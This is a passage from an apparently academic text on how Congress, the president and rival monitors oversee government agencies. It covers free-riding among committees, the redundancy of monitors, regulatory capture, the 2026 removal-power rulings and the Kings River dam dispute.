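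An agency with several overseers gains when each waits for another to investigate, but not when each rewards it only a little. In the $10.3 million example, an agency facing uninformed committees that act jointly receives rewards worth about $65,000 more than its effort costs it. This surplus falls to about $30,000 when the committees act separately, because they ask for less and pay less. A successful audit eliminates the surplus.

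### When better audits leave the overseers worse off

Gailmard shows that making audits more reliable, an obvious remedy, can backfire. Suppose an audit costs 2 and succeeds 70 per cent of the time, and the information is still worth 10 to each committee. A second audit then adds 2.1 to each committee's expected benefit, slightly more than the audit costs, so both committees buy one. Together they have a 91 per cent chance of learning the truth and a joint gain of 14.2 after paying for the audits.

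If the success rate rises slightly, to 75 per cent, a second audit adds only 1.875, because the first is more likely to have succeeded. One committee therefore drops out and relies on the other. The chance of learning the truth falls to 75 per cent, and the joint gain falls to 13, compared with 14.75 if both had continued.

Such reversals occur only over some ranges of cost and reliability, and a large enough improvement still leaves the committees better off. If audits always succeeded, one would be enough, and the joint gain would be 18. Gailmard finds more generally that better audits widen the range of costs at which committees audit too little, because more of the benefit goes to a committee that did not pay for the audit.

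Specialist oversight committees can have the same problem. A committee that also writes legislation can use what it learns to draft a popular bill and take the credit, whereas a pure oversight committee mainly produces information that everyone shares. Gailmard finds that when oversight has more weight in a committee's work, too little oversight occurs across a wider range of oversight costs. As suggestive support, Gailmard notes Aberbach's finding that oversight committees had the least developed information networks.

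### What keeps the problem in check

Some of the benefits of an audit go only to the committee that carries it out. Its chair may appear on the news as an opponent of waste, and voters may remember. If this publicity is worth 2, the second audit in the earlier example is worth 4.5 to the committee that carries it out, which exceeds its cost of 4. Gailmard assumes that a committee gets this private benefit whether or not its audit reveals anything, so publicity may also give committees a reason to hold hearings that find very little.

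Fire alarms make it easier for legislators to learn about agencies, and McCubbins and Schwartz thought they required almost no effort from legislators. Gailmard replies that the groups that complain may not know some facts, such as the underlying cost of a project, and that legislators may have to offer concessions in return for help. Free-riding should therefore be worse for hidden costs than for visible harms. A farmer whose shipment is stuck at the border will call a legislator, but is unlikely to know whether the customs service could have run its programme for less.

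Gailmard also assumes that one audit's success does not depend on the other's. If both committees rely on the same agency records, a second audit will often fail for the same reason as the first. The second audit is then worth less even to the two committees together, so less is lost if nobody does it. The argument that overlapping oversight provides a valuable second look therefore requires the two audits to be at least partly independent.

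Committees can also coordinate. Because they deal with one another repeatedly, a committee that never does its share may get less help from the others later, and party leaders can press members to take on dull investigations. Gailmard suggests that free-riding may help explain the Legislative Reorganization Act of 1946, which greatly expanded committee staffs and so made oversight easier for everyone. The more usual explanation is that legislators gain more from proposing new policies than from checking on old ones. Both explanations could be true, and the act alone is not enough evidence to choose between them.

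Bernheim and Whinston describe two more formal solutions. The principals could all deal with an intermediary, who alone would set the agent's rewards, or they could accept payments from a "principals' principal" that give each of them a reason to act for the group. The first solution works only if the principals cannot deal with the agent directly. Under the second, they keep making their own offers to the agent, but the principals' principal must not deal with the agent. Congress could appoint a single body to stand between its committees and an agency, but a committee that disliked the results could still summon the agency's head to a hearing.

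## The view that rival overseers discipline agencies

Defenders of divided control mainly emphasize that several overseers give outsiders several chances to learn what an agency has done wrong, although each overseer may reward the agency too little. Their case goes back to James Madison, who wrote in *The Federalist* in 1788 that "ambition must be made to counteract ambition". On this view, officials will watch one another closely if each stands to gain by it. Later writers have added probability theory and economic models. They are mostly concerned with conduct an agency would like to hide, such as falsified records, wasted money or favours to the firms it regulates.

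### Why a second monitor helps

The political scientist Martin Landau's *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969) challenged the view, common among reformers of public administration, that duplication is waste. It opens with an airliner that landed safely despite a damaged rudder, because the pilot could compensate with other parts of the aircraft. Landau argued that an organisation, too, can be more reliable than any of its parts. Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022), a commentary on military purchasing, repeats his central claim, which he took from the mathematician John von Neumann, that adding backups one at a time makes failure exponentially less likely.

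Suppose a House committee, a Senate committee and an inspector general each have a 0.5 chance of catching a particular abuse, and one monitor's success does not depend on another's. All three miss it with probability 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.125, so at least one catches it with probability 0.875. For n monitors who each succeed with probability p, the formula is:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

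The difference can be enough to deter an official. If the loss from being caught is 1.5 times the gain from the abuse, the expected loss rises from 0.75 times the gain under one monitor to about 1.3 times under three, and the abuse is no longer worthwhile. A fourth monitor would raise the chance of detection only from 0.875 to about 0.94, so the benefit of adding monitors soon shrinks.

Landau also thought that an organisation needs some overlap to notice its errors. In a passage quoted in Acquisition Talk's *DoD's attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021), Landau writes that one with the "absolutely minimal number of parts" could not detect error. Acquisition Talk gives rocket launches as an example. The U.S. Department of Defense was paying over $400 million on average for a launch, and had little way of knowing that this was too much until a second supplier, SpaceX,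 showed that a rocket could reach low Earth orbit for under $100 million. The two prices are not strictly comparable, because military launches often go to higher orbits.

### How the 87.5 per cent shrinks

Monitors often rely on the same evidence. Suppose that in a quarter of cases the agency has falsified its records so well that nobody can detect the abuse, and that in the rest each monitor independently succeeds two-thirds of the time. Each still catches half of all abuses, but the three together catch 72 per cent, and adding more monitors could never raise the figure above 75. If the monitors always succeeded or failed together, three would catch only 50 per cent, the same as one.

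Jonathan Bendor addressed this problem in *Parallel Systems* (1985), a study of redundancy in American public transport agencies. He argued that backups can be useful without being fully independent, as long as they do not always fail together. The example supports this, since 72 per cent is still well above 50.

Extra monitors can also create new dangers. Scott Sagan argued this about guards at nuclear plants in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), after the September 11 attacks had prompted calls for larger guard forces. Every new guard is another person whom terrorists might recruit. Guards may also relax because they expect colleagues to act, and managers who feel safer may take more risks. Ghaffarzadegan simulated all three effects in *How a System Backfires*. Infiltration by insiders made security worse as the guard force grew, and shirking added to the damage. Greater risk-taking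 did not by itself cause extra guards to reduce security, but it left the system more vulnerable to infiltrators. Bunn replied in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job* that these arguments show only that the size of a guard force needs careful thought, and that more guards might still bring a substantial benefit. Congressional oversight has a similar trade-off, because each committee with access to an agency's secrets is another possible source of leaks.

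The arithmetic also holds only if all the monitors examine the same conduct. If three committees each watch a different third of an agency's work and catch half the abuses there, they catch half the total, because each part has only one monitor. Hathaway et al. describe how this can happen in national security. The armed services committees may approve a programme to train a foreign partner's forces without knowing that the CIA already runs essentially the same programme, which other committees oversee.

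Free-riding lowers the figure further. Gailmard showed that committees may each leave a costly audit to the other. Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, modeled monitors who all do some work but choose how much, and who all suffer the same punishment if an error gets through. Each new monitor makes it more likely that somebody else will catch the error, so the others try less hard. Cheng proved that adding a monitor makes the team more reliable only if a small reduction in effort lowers the marginal cost of vigilance enough.

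In a borderline case of Cheng's model, halving a monitor's chance of missing an error always takes the same amount of resources. If a single monitor would catch 50 per cent of errors, three monitors will each catch only about 21 per cent and together still catch 50 per cent, dividing one monitor's work among themselves. If each monitor must also spend resources in proportion to its own chance of catching an error, three monitors can catch fewer errors than one would. At one level of this additional spending, three monitors together catch about 38 per cent of errors, where one would catch 50 per cent.

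More monitors also raise more false alarms. If each independently has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly accusing an honest agency, the chance that at least one of three will do so is 27 per cent. Where each overseer can halt an agency's work on suspicion, adding overseers may therefore reduce misconduct but also slow the agency's work.

Landau and Bendor wrote mainly about several agencies that share a task. *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (Ting 2003) examines the same setting but lets agencies choose their policies and levels of effort, whereas earlier work had taken their behaviour as given. Ting found that a second agency can help a principal whose policy goals differ from those of the agencies. The benefit is smaller if even one agency already wants roughly what the principal wants, and several agencies may accomplish less than one if each leaves the work to the others.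 A principal who can take the task away from an agency may not need a second agency.

Ting's results qualify Bendor's case for redundancy without overturning it, since redundancy still helps a principal whose agents disagree with it.

### A reason to look

Free-riding is worst when monitors share the benefits of a discovery and gain nothing extra by making it themselves. Rivals do gain, because a House majority that embarrasses the other party's president by exposing a scandal may win seats. The president's allies would rather keep the scandal hidden.

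Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole gave this idea a formal basis in *Advocates* (1999). Suppose Congress must decide whether to close a programme, and can reward an investigator only according to the decision that follows. A diligent investigator may find a strong argument on each side, and Congress then makes the same decision as it would if an idle investigator had found nothing. It therefore can't reward diligence in that case without also rewarding idleness. If Congress appoints one investigator to argue for closure and another to argue against, and rewards the winner, both have a reason to work. Each will hide evidence that hurts its own side, but the other has a reason to look for it.

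American intelligence agencies provide mixed evidence for this view. Between 1956 and 1971 the FBI ran a secret programme, COINTELPRO, to disrupt political groups. The president's party controlled neither chamber of Congress for nearly half of that time, yet Congress did not expose the programme. It came to light after burglars took files from an FBI office in 1971 and sent copies to newspapers. In 1975, after further press reports about the CIA, the Senate set up the Church Committee and the House set up what became the Pike Committee. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight of Intelligence*, their hearings revealed how extensive the agencies' abuses might have been and that permanent oversight committees might be needed.

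For years, party rivalry had given Congress a motive to investigate, but legislators did not know where to look until somebody outside government showed them. The Church Committee also exposed abuses under Democratic presidents, although Democrats controlled the Senate. Partisan advantage cannot explain this, but a wish to strengthen Congress against the executive might.

A rival overseer also has reason to accuse an agency that has done nothing wrong. Voters who understand this will discount the accusation unless documents or sworn testimony support it. Rivalry is therefore a better safeguard when overseers can compel an agency to produce records than when they can only complain.

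### Fewer safe choices

In the gridlock model, disagreement among overseers gives an agency more discretion because they must agree on a statute before they can reverse the agency's decisions. Disagreement can reduce discretion when each overseer can punish the agency alone, because the agency then has to find a policy that all of them will tolerate.

On the earlier scale of regulatory strictness, the House wants 30, the Senate 45, the president 70 and the agency 60. No new statute can replace a policy between 30 and 70. But suppose each overseer will punish the agency, through hearings, budget cuts or dismissals, for any policy more than 25 points from the one it prefers. The House then accepts nothing above 55 and the president nothing below 45. Only policies from 45 to 55 are safe, so the agency sets 55, the closest of these to its preferred 60. If it answered to the president alone, it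 could set 60.

The discipline fails if the overseers are so far apart that no policy is acceptable to all of them. If each tolerates a deviation of only 15 points, the House accepts nothing above 45 and the president nothing below 55, so the agency has to offend one of them. If it chooses 60, the Senate and the president accept the policy and only the House objects. The agency gets exactly what it wanted but faces hostile hearings. Whether it will choose 60 depends on how much the House can harm it and how far the president will protect it.

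### Why capture costs more when regulators are separate

An agency may also serve an industry at the public's expense, which economists call capture. Laffont and Martimort (1999) showed in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* that splitting regulatory tasks can make capture harder, even if no regulator is public-spirited. The mechanism depends on what each regulator knows.

Suppose an electricity company is hiding two facts, either of which would show that its costs are lower than it admits. Keeping the first fact secret is worth $6 million to the company if the second also stays secret, but only $2 million if the second comes out. A single regulator who knows both facts can tell when silence is worth $6 million and demand a bribe of nearly that much. A regulator who knows only the first fact cannot tell whether the second will come out, and can be sure of a bribe only by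 asking for $2 million or less. The legislature can therefore keep this regulator honest with a reward of just over $2 million, instead of the $6 million or so it would need for the single regulator.

Laffont and Martimort assume that regulators make only "safe" offers, which the firm will accept whatever its circumstances. A regulator willing to risk a refusal might ask for more, and their result does not cover that case. The bribes stay small because regulators don't know each other's findings. Sharing all their information helps overseers who only want to find waste, but it can make corrupt ones easier to bribe.

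Oversight can also be divided between monitors who inspect a risky firm before an accident and monitors who investigate afterwards. In *The Public Management of Risk*, Hiriart, Martimort and Pouyet (2010) find that this separation makes an investigation after an accident more likely and helps to prevent capture. In American aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration regulates airlines, while the National Transportation Safety Board, an independent agency, investigates crashes. Because the Board's investigators did not certify the aircraft, they have less reason to defend its certification.

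These safeguards have drawbacks. *Renegotiation design with multiple regulators* (Martimort 1999) models a firm with two regulators, one of which moves before the other. The firm keeps less of the surplus it earns from private information than it would under a single regulator, but production is also less efficient. Divided control also doesn't protect equally against every favour an interest group might want. A group that needs three overseers to approve something has to win over all three, but a group that only wants to stop a rule may need just one, so divided control can make obstruction easier.

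### Two regulators who do not coordinate

Caro Burnett and Carrasco (2011), in *Coordination and the Provision of Incentives to a Common Regulated Firm*, examine whether separate regulators monitor too little, as the free-riding argument predicts. A firm in their model carries out a public project. Its manager can work to reduce the cost but can also divert money, for instance by buying supplies at inflated prices from a company the manager owns. The project costs:

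c = θ − e₁ + e₂

θ is again the underlying cost, e₁ is the saving from honest effort, and e₂ is the money diverted. Regulators can set a cost target, and they can recover a share q of the diverted money by monitoring the firm.

The following figures apply the formulas from their worked example to a project whose underlying cost is equally likely to lie anywhere between $5 million and $5.5 million, and is actually $5.3 million:

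| Arrangement | Project cost | Honest savings | Money diverted | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One regulator | $4.6 million | $850,000 | $150,000 | None |
| Two that coordinate fully | $4.6 million | $800,000 | $100,000 | 10% |
| Two that monitor jointly but pay separately | $4.9 million | $600,000 | $200,000 | 20% |
| Two that do everything separately | $4.9 million | $400,000 to $550,000 | Under $150,000 | 30% to 60% |

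As in Gailmard's model, the firm earns a surplus from information that only it has. Regulators who pay the firm separately accept a looser cost target to limit that surplus, and the project's cost rises from $4.6 million to $4.9 million.

A looser target makes it easier to divert money, which gives the regulators more reason to monitor. Monitoring also reduces the firm's surplus, because a firm that diverts less needs to save less elsewhere to meet the same target. Each regulator acting separately gives this benefit extra weight, so it monitors more than the two would choose together. When the regulators also set their monitoring separately, this effect outweighs the temptation to free-ride, and the firm diverts less than it would under one regulator.

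This partly supports rival oversight, but the public still pays $300,000 more for the project than it would under one regulator. Caro Burnett and Carrasco conclude that two regulators who coordinate fully are best, and that separate monitoring may be worthwhile only where that is impossible.

Their result also depends on each regulator's work making the other's more valuable, as when one holds the firm's bank records and the other its invoices. In the worked example, neither can recover any money unless both monitor, so a single regulator recovers nothing, and if each expects the other to do nothing, neither will monitor. The redundancy arithmetic instead assumes that any monitor can catch an abuse alone, so each one's effort makes the others' less valuable. Caro Burnett and Carrasco note that in an earlier model with this second kind of monitoring, by Fahad Khalil and co-authors, principals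 monitored less when they did not coordinate.

### Checks inside the executive branch

Some legal scholars want rivalry within the executive branch as well as between branches. Neal Katyal's *Internal Separation of Powers* (2006) argued that Congress had largely stopped checking the president and proposed, as a second-best solution, setting parts of the executive against one another. Departments would have overlapping responsibilities, some actions would need review by a second agency, and an impartial official would settle disputes between agencies. Agencies would also report to Congress, and civil service protections would let career officials disagree with their superiors without losing their jobs. The State Department's "dissent channel" already lets diplomats send objections to senior officials.

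Jon Michaels developed a related argument in *Constitutional Coup* (2017), where he sees three rivals inside the modern agency. Political appointees pursue the president's programme, career civil servants contribute expertise and are hard to dismiss, and members of the public comment on proposed rules and may challenge them in court. Judges help keep the contest fair by requiring agencies to follow the law and explain their decisions. Michaels worries most about privatisation, because a contractor who depends on an agency's leaders for the next contract has much less reason to contradict them than a civil servant with a secure job.

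Critics object that voters elected none of these people, though they chose the appointees indirectly. Civil servants who delay a president's policy may be frustrating the voters' choice, and the businesses and organised groups that comment on rules are not a representative sample of the public. Defenders can answer that elected legislators created the civil service protections and the comment process by statute, and that objecting to a policy does not give a career official the power to decide it.

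This answer works better for some objections than for others. In the spatial models, drift comes from the kind of officials Katyal and Michaels want to protect. Suppose the president wants a pollution limit of 6 and the agency's staff want 8. Staff who warn that the evidence cannot justify 6 in court are acting as a check, but staff who hold back the analysis needed to defend 6 because they prefer 8 are getting their own way. Outsiders may find the two hard to tell apart, which is one reason to require staff to put their objections in writing.

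### When all three views are correct

The gridlock view, the free-riding view and the view that rivals discipline agencies can all be true of one agency, because they apply to different parts of its work. An agency gains discretion over policy when everybody can see what it has done, its overseers disagree about whether to change it, and none of them alone can punish the agency severely enough to deter it. More monitoring would not reduce this discretion, because the overseers already know what the agency did.

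Agencies are likely to have slack where good work is hard to measure, an audit is expensive, and the overseer who pays for the audit gets little of the benefit. Rivalry between overseers can reduce it if one of them gains a private reward for finding waste, but few legislators win votes by showing that a project could have cost 5 per cent less.

Rival overseers are most likely to deter misconduct that an agency hides and that voters would condemn. For deterrence to work, at least one overseer must benefit from exposing the misconduct, have access to evidence the agency does not control, and be able to act on what it finds without the others' consent.

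The pollution agency could meet all three sets of conditions in the same year. It openly sets its limit at 8, which Congress and the president cannot agree to replace. Its staff spend more than necessary on the monitoring network because no committee will pay for an audit. Yet an official who might otherwise take money from a factory owner refuses it because the president's opponents in the House would subpoena the bank records.

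## The view that one elected official should command the agencies

The gridlock, free-riding and rivalry arguments all assume that an agency will have several overseers. Supporters of the unitary executive would put one of them, the president, in command. Their main argument is that when several people share control of an agency, each can blame the others for a bad decision, and voters cannot easily tell who is responsible. If the president can dismiss the head of any agency, the president is responsible for what every agency does. Agency heads also can no longer appeal from one overseer to another, because a friendly committee chair cannot save an official whom the president is free to dismiss.

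The Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) rests partly on this argument. In the majority opinion, Chief Justice John Roberts quotes Alexander Hamilton's warning in *The Federalist* that putting several people in charge of the executive "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility". Charles Pinckney, a delegate to the Constitutional Convention of 1787, said that an able council would thwart the president, while a president with a weak one would "shelter himself under their sanction". A modern president can likewise blame a decision that he or she privately welcomed on an independent agency, whose leaders have some protection from dismissal.

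In *Presidential Administration* (2001), Elena Kagan, then a law professor, described the growth of White House control over agencies and defended it as good government that made them more accountable. Roberts quotes a footnote in which Kagan wrote that insulating an agency from the president tends to increase Congress's authority over it. On this account, independence mainly moves influence from the president to Congress and gives the agency's own officials little extra freedom. As a justice, Kagan joined the dissent in *Slaughter*, which would have let Congress limit presidential control.

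Presidents had extended their control over agencies before the Court ruled. The White House had long reviewed major rules from ordinary executive agencies, and an executive order of February 2025 extended this review to many independent ones. Commissioners who resisted the reviewers could still cite the statutes that protected them from dismissal.

### The end of *Humphrey's Executor*

For ninety years, the main legal obstacle to full presidential command was *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935). President Franklin Roosevelt had dismissed William Humphrey, a conservative member of the Federal Trade Commission, without citing inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance in office, the only grounds the statute allowed. Humphrey soon died, and the executor of his estate sued for back pay. In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Court had let the president dismiss a postmaster without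 the Senate's consent, but it held unanimously that the commission was different because its work was "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial" and it exercised no executive power. Congress later gave the leaders of many other agencies the same protection.

In March 2025, President Donald Trump dismissed the commission's two Democratic members. He cited no statutory ground either, and told them their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued and won in the trial court, which had to follow the 1935 decision in *Humphrey's Executor*. On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court voted six to three to reverse the trial court's ruling and overrule *Humphrey's Executor*.

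Roberts reasons that the Constitution gives "the executive Power" to one person, that other officials are the president's assistants, and that they are not really assistants if they can defy the president. He also cites a 1789 debate in the First Congress, in which the House deleted a clause making the Secretary of Foreign Affairs "removable by the President" because it might have suggested that Congress was granting a power the president already had. Roberts argues that the commission plainly exercises executive power today. It enforces about 80 statutes, writes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues them in federal court.

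Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent disputes this history. The Constitution mentions removal only in connection with impeachment, and Hamilton wrote that the Senate's consent would be necessary "to displace as well as to appoint". Sotomayor reads the 1789 debate as settling only whether the president could dismiss officials when Congress had not addressed the matter. Congress and more than a dozen presidents had built agencies on the understanding that Congress could restrict removal.

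Sotomayor replies that accountability is one value among several, including continuity and impartial administration. The president could also influence the commission without being able to dismiss its members at will, by choosing its chair, shaping its budget and removing commissioners who did their jobs badly. Sotomayor notes that its priorities changed noticeably between the Bush, Obama, Trump and Biden administrations. If presidents could already redirect the commission, voters gain less from the ruling than Roberts suggests, but the commission also loses less independence.

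The ruling formally covers only the Federal Trade Commission. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can probably now dismiss members of dozens of similar bodies without cause. The Court did not define the limits of executive power. It left open whether Congress can protect judges of specialised courts, such as the Tax Court, from removal, whether the president can directly dismiss "inferior officers", who work under an agency's head, and what the decision means for the civil service.

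The last question matters a good deal for bureaucratic discretion, because the officials whose preferences cause drift in the formal models are often career staff. A president who commands only the head of an agency still depends on that person to supervise everyone below. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who joined the majority, notes in a separate opinion that the administration has already moved to strip tens of thousands more positions of their usual protection against dismissal by classifying them as policy jobs.

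### An exception for the central bank

On the same day, the Supreme Court ruled the other way by five votes to four in *Trump v. Cook* (2026), another opinion by Roberts. The case concerned the Federal Reserve, the central bank. Its governors serve 14-year terms, and the president can remove them only "for cause". In August 2025 the head of a federal housing agency accused one governor, Lisa Cook, of committing mortgage fraud before she took office. Trump demanded her resignation on social media and announced her dismissal five days later.

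The Court held that judges can review whether the president had cause, and that the reason must be substantial. How substantial a reason is depends partly on how serious the alleged misconduct is and whether it bears on the governor's duties. The president must also explain the evidence and give the governor a chance to answer before deciding. Trump had done neither, so Cook stayed in office while the lawsuit continued. The Court did not decide whether the mortgage allegations were true or would amount to cause, and it left Trump free to try again to remove her with a proper procedure.

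The Court also upheld the protection, although the government had not challenged it. Roberts reasoned that the Federal Reserve follows the First and Second Banks of the United States, which early Congresses had also kept out of the president's control. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), Justice Amy Coney Barrett saw "serious tension" with *Slaughter* and thought that the Court should not have decided the question. Justice Clarence Thomas would have either left the question alone or struck the protection down.

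The tension is clearest when Roberts discusses the influence a president gains from officials' fear of dismissal, which he treats as the source of accountability in one opinion and as a threat to sound policy in the other. If any misstep could cost governors their jobs, he writes, the risk would weigh on them as they decided how to vote. The president now has influence over the Federal Trade Commission through the same fear, usually without dismissing anyone.

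He justifies treating the two bodies differently on historical grounds, but there is also a practical reason to protect a central bank. Politicians may want to give up control where they expect short-term gains to tempt them. During the Revolutionary War, the Continental Congress printed so much money that its currency became almost worthless, and it then chartered a bank that it did not control. Sotomayor asks why this reasoning should apply only to monetary policy. A president might be just as tempted to relax a nuclear safety rule before an election and leave the consequences to a successor.

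### What dismissal at will changes in the spatial example

In the spatial example, where the gridlock interval runs from 30 to 70, an agency whose leaders are legally protected from dismissal can set policy at 60, the point it prefers. A president who wants 70 and can dismiss those leaders at will can order 70 instead, which is just as safe from a new statute. The overseers' disagreement protects the same range of policies in both cases, but in the second the president chooses among them instead of the agency.

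Changes of president also have larger effects under full presidential command. When a president who wants 40 takes office, a protected agency moves policy 15 points, from 60 to 45, while a president in full command moves it 30 points, from 70 to 40. Full command therefore gives voters a policy closer to the one their president promised, and it gives firms more reason to wait for the next election before buying equipment.

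Commanding the agencies gives a president less control over policy when Congress can override a veto. In the earlier override case, Congress could overturn any policy above 58, so a president who wants 70 would have to settle for 58, just as the agency did.

In his concurrence, Gorsuch asks whether Congress would have given independent agencies so much power if it had known that presidents would come to control them. Suppose the House's ideal policy was 30, policy stood at 0 before the original statute because there was no regulation, and the House expected an independent commission to set it at 50. The statute would have brought policy from 30 points away from the House's ideal to 20. If a president whose ideal was 70 commanded the commission, policy would have ended up 40 points away, and the House would have been better off passing nothing.

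The House can no longer reverse its decision alone. Both chambers would prefer 50 to 70, but the president would veto a bill restoring 50. Gorsuch calls this a "ratchet effect," in which Congress can hand over a power by simple majority but may need two-thirds of both chambers to get it back. His remedy is for judges to enforce limits on what Congress can delegate. That would reduce both the president's and the agency's discretion and increase judges' influence over policy.

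Congress could also try to divide control by requiring more than a bare majority of commissioners to approve any action, as the Congressional Research Service suggests. Suppose a commission has five seats, no party may hold more than three, and it needs four votes to act. The president's party needs at least one vote from the other side. If the president dismisses the two minority members, the remaining three cannot act. If the law instead requires only four-fifths of the members in office, the three can act without them. The four-vote rule stops a president from using the commission after dismissing the minority members, but it also lets a president who dislikes the commission's work shut it down by dismissing commissioners.

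### Whether command produces results

A president may be able to order a policy and still not get it, because someone has to gather the evidence, draft the rule and defend it in court. *Presidential Control and Administrative Capacity* (Bednar 2025) distinguishes control from capacity. Control is the ability to direct an agency's work towards one's own policies, and capacity is the expertise, experience and teamwork an agency needs to choose a policy and complete the required procedures. The paper uses a survey of federal executives who work on rules, more than 115 million federal personnel records, and over 5,000 rulemakings from three presidencies.

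The survey supports the view that presidents are powerful, since executives reported that presidents and their representatives had a great deal of control over which rules agencies worked on. Bednar also used statistical models to compare how often agencies completed their rules, allowing for differences in presidential control and in the president's priorities. Agencies with low capacity were less likely to finish their rules, and presidents struggled to carry out their agendas in these agencies whether or not they had significant control over them.

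Bednar concludes that control and capacity are complements, so more of one cannot make up for a lack of the other. They may also conflict, because an agency under tight presidential control may find it harder to hire experienced experts. Tighter control could therefore leave a president worse off. Suppose a hypothetical agency completes 80 per cent of its rules, and 60 per cent of the completed rules are what the president wanted. The president then succeeds on 48 per cent of all the rules. If tighter control raises the 60 per cent to 90 per cent, but so many experts leave that the agency completes only half its rules, the president succeeds on 45 per cent.

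The study is good evidence against assuming that legal control is enough, but agencies with low capacity may also regulate harder subjects or face more determined opponents, which could explain some of their unfinished rules. A completed rule may still differ from what the president wanted. The data also predate *Slaughter*, so they cannot show what happens when a president can dismiss the leaders of formerly independent agencies at will.

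Low capacity hinders some presidents more than others. Repealing a rule usually takes another rulemaking, so a president who wants to deregulate needs skilled staff, as does one who wants new rules. But a president who only wants an agency to bring fewer cases needs hardly any staff.

Bednar's findings also make it harder to identify agencies that escape control. If a president orders a rule and it never appears, career officials may have resisted, or they may have been too few or too inexperienced to finish it. In the second case, the failure is neither drift nor slack, and giving the president more power to dismiss people would not help.

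### Who checks the commander

The president is also an agent, whose principals are the voters. Giving the president sole command of the agencies may keep them closer to the president's wishes, but it may also make it easier for the president to depart from the public's. Voters have one vote every four years to judge everything a president's agencies have done, from merger policy to workplace safety. They may strongly dislike one agency's conduct and still re-elect the president for other reasons. A president in a second term cannot run again, and so does not face even the threat of losing re-election.

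Gorsuch favours the president's power to remove officials but worries about the combined power of many agencies. A business that has displeased the White House might survive an investigation by the communications regulator, he writes, but then face a hostile trade rule, a workplace safety case and a prosecution under new securities rules. When separate commissions made these decisions, a president who wanted to punish the business had to persuade several groups of officials they could not easily dismiss. Sotomayor likewise warns that presidents could use the agencies to punish enemies and reward allies.

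Roberts answers that the president is "not all powerful", and cites cases in which the Court ruled against presidents. Congress can also still hold hearings and refuse funding, and judges can set aside unlawful rules, so an agency under presidential command still has several overseers. But its leaders have lost protection when they refuse an order or tell another overseer something the president would rather hide.

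The accountability argument is weaker when an agency loses its rival officials. Voters need to know what happened as well as whom to blame, and rival officials are among those best placed to tell them. Minority-party members of the Federal Trade Commission took part in its decisions and could report publicly on what the majority was doing. After the dismissals of March 2025, only two commissioners remained, both Republicans.

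## Whether agencies gain room when their overseers pull apart: cases and measurements

The Army Corps of Engineers and J. Edgar Hoover's FBI were both part of ordinary executive departments, so presidents could dismiss their heads, a power that *Slaughter* extended to the Federal Trade Commission only in 2026. Both agencies still used Congress against a president and gave up something in return for its help.

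### The dam on the Kings River

In 1940 the Army Corps of Engineers and the Bureau of Reclamation each proposed to build much the same dam on the Kings River in California's Central Valley. The Corps, part of the War Department, specialised in navigation and flood control. The Bureau, part of the Interior Department, supplied irrigation water to farms in the West. The political scientist Arthur Maass covered the dispute in the final chapter of *Muddy waters* (1951), a book about how accountable the Corps was.

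The choice of builder mattered to local landowners because of a 1926 reclamation law. Under that law, the government would not supply water for more than 160 acres of any one owner's land unless the owner agreed to sell the rest at a price that excluded the value the project had added. The rule was meant to spread the benefit of federal spending among family farms. In *United States of America v. Tulare Lake Canal Company*, federal appeals judge Browning (1976) recorded that more than 280,000 of the million acres in the area were over the limit. One company owned a tract of more than 60,000 acres.

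The Corps wanted to build the dam and offered local people attractive terms. They would run the finished dam under War Department regulations and pay for their irrigation benefits in one lump sum, whereas the Bureau meant to keep the dam and collect forty yearly payments. The water users supported the Corps at hearings before the House Flood Control Committee in 1940 and 1941. They said then that they feared for their existing water rights. The 160-acre rule did not come up until later.

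President Franklin Roosevelt chose the Bureau, on the ground that the project was mainly for irrigation. In May 1941 he repeated the decision in letters to Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, and to the committee's chairman. According to the National Park Service's *Franklin D. Roosevelt and Conservation*, a collection of his papers, the Interior Department drafted both letters, so the Corps was resisting an order that its rival had written. Stimson replied that all his department's civil works followed "specific Congressional directives", that Congress had required the Corps to report on the river, and that he would take no further action. His reply largely complied with Roosevelt's decision, but the committee already had the Corps's report.

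The committee left the dam out of its 1941 flood control bill in deference to Roosevelt, then recommended in a separate report that the Corps build it. Congress took no further action for three years. In 1944 Roosevelt offered a fallback, under which the Interior Department would administer irrigation from any dam the Corps built. Congress accepted this in the Flood Control Act of 1944, which gave construction to the Corps and, in section 8, put the irrigation water under reclamation law. The senator managing the bill said that the Corps had "absolutely no objection whatsoever" to the arrangement. Roosevelt could have kept the Corps off the river by vetoing the bill, but that would also have blocked its many other flood projects.

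The Corps had won the construction job but given up the land question, which mattered much more to its allies than to its engineers. Those allies spent the next four decades trying to reverse that concession. In 1946 President Harry Truman ordered his budget director to withhold the construction money until there was a decision on who would repay what (Truman Library, 1946). The Corps had largely finished the dam by 1954. In 1957 and again in 1961, the Interior Department refused to approve contracts that would have let landowners escape the 160-acre rule by paying off construction costs. The landowners could wait, because even a dam run only for flood control gave them an estimated 10 to 25 per cent of the irrigation benefits they could expect under full operation.

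The two sides eventually agreed to a test case. The government sued in 1963, lost in 1972 and won on appeal in 1976. In October 1982 Congress changed the law. Under *43 USC 390ll*, the ownership limits no longer apply to land that benefits from Corps projects, unless a statute has made the project part of a reclamation project or the Interior Department has supplied works to control or carry the water.

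On construction, the Corps and the House committee both got what they wanted against the president's wishes. This looks like escape in the strict sense, but influence may simply have passed from the president to the committee. Maass seems to have leaned towards the second reading. According to the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' oral history *Water Resources People and Issues*, he argued that Congress could more or less get its way on water projects through the Corps. To tell the two readings apart, a researcher would need a case in which the Corps wanted a dam and the committee did not.

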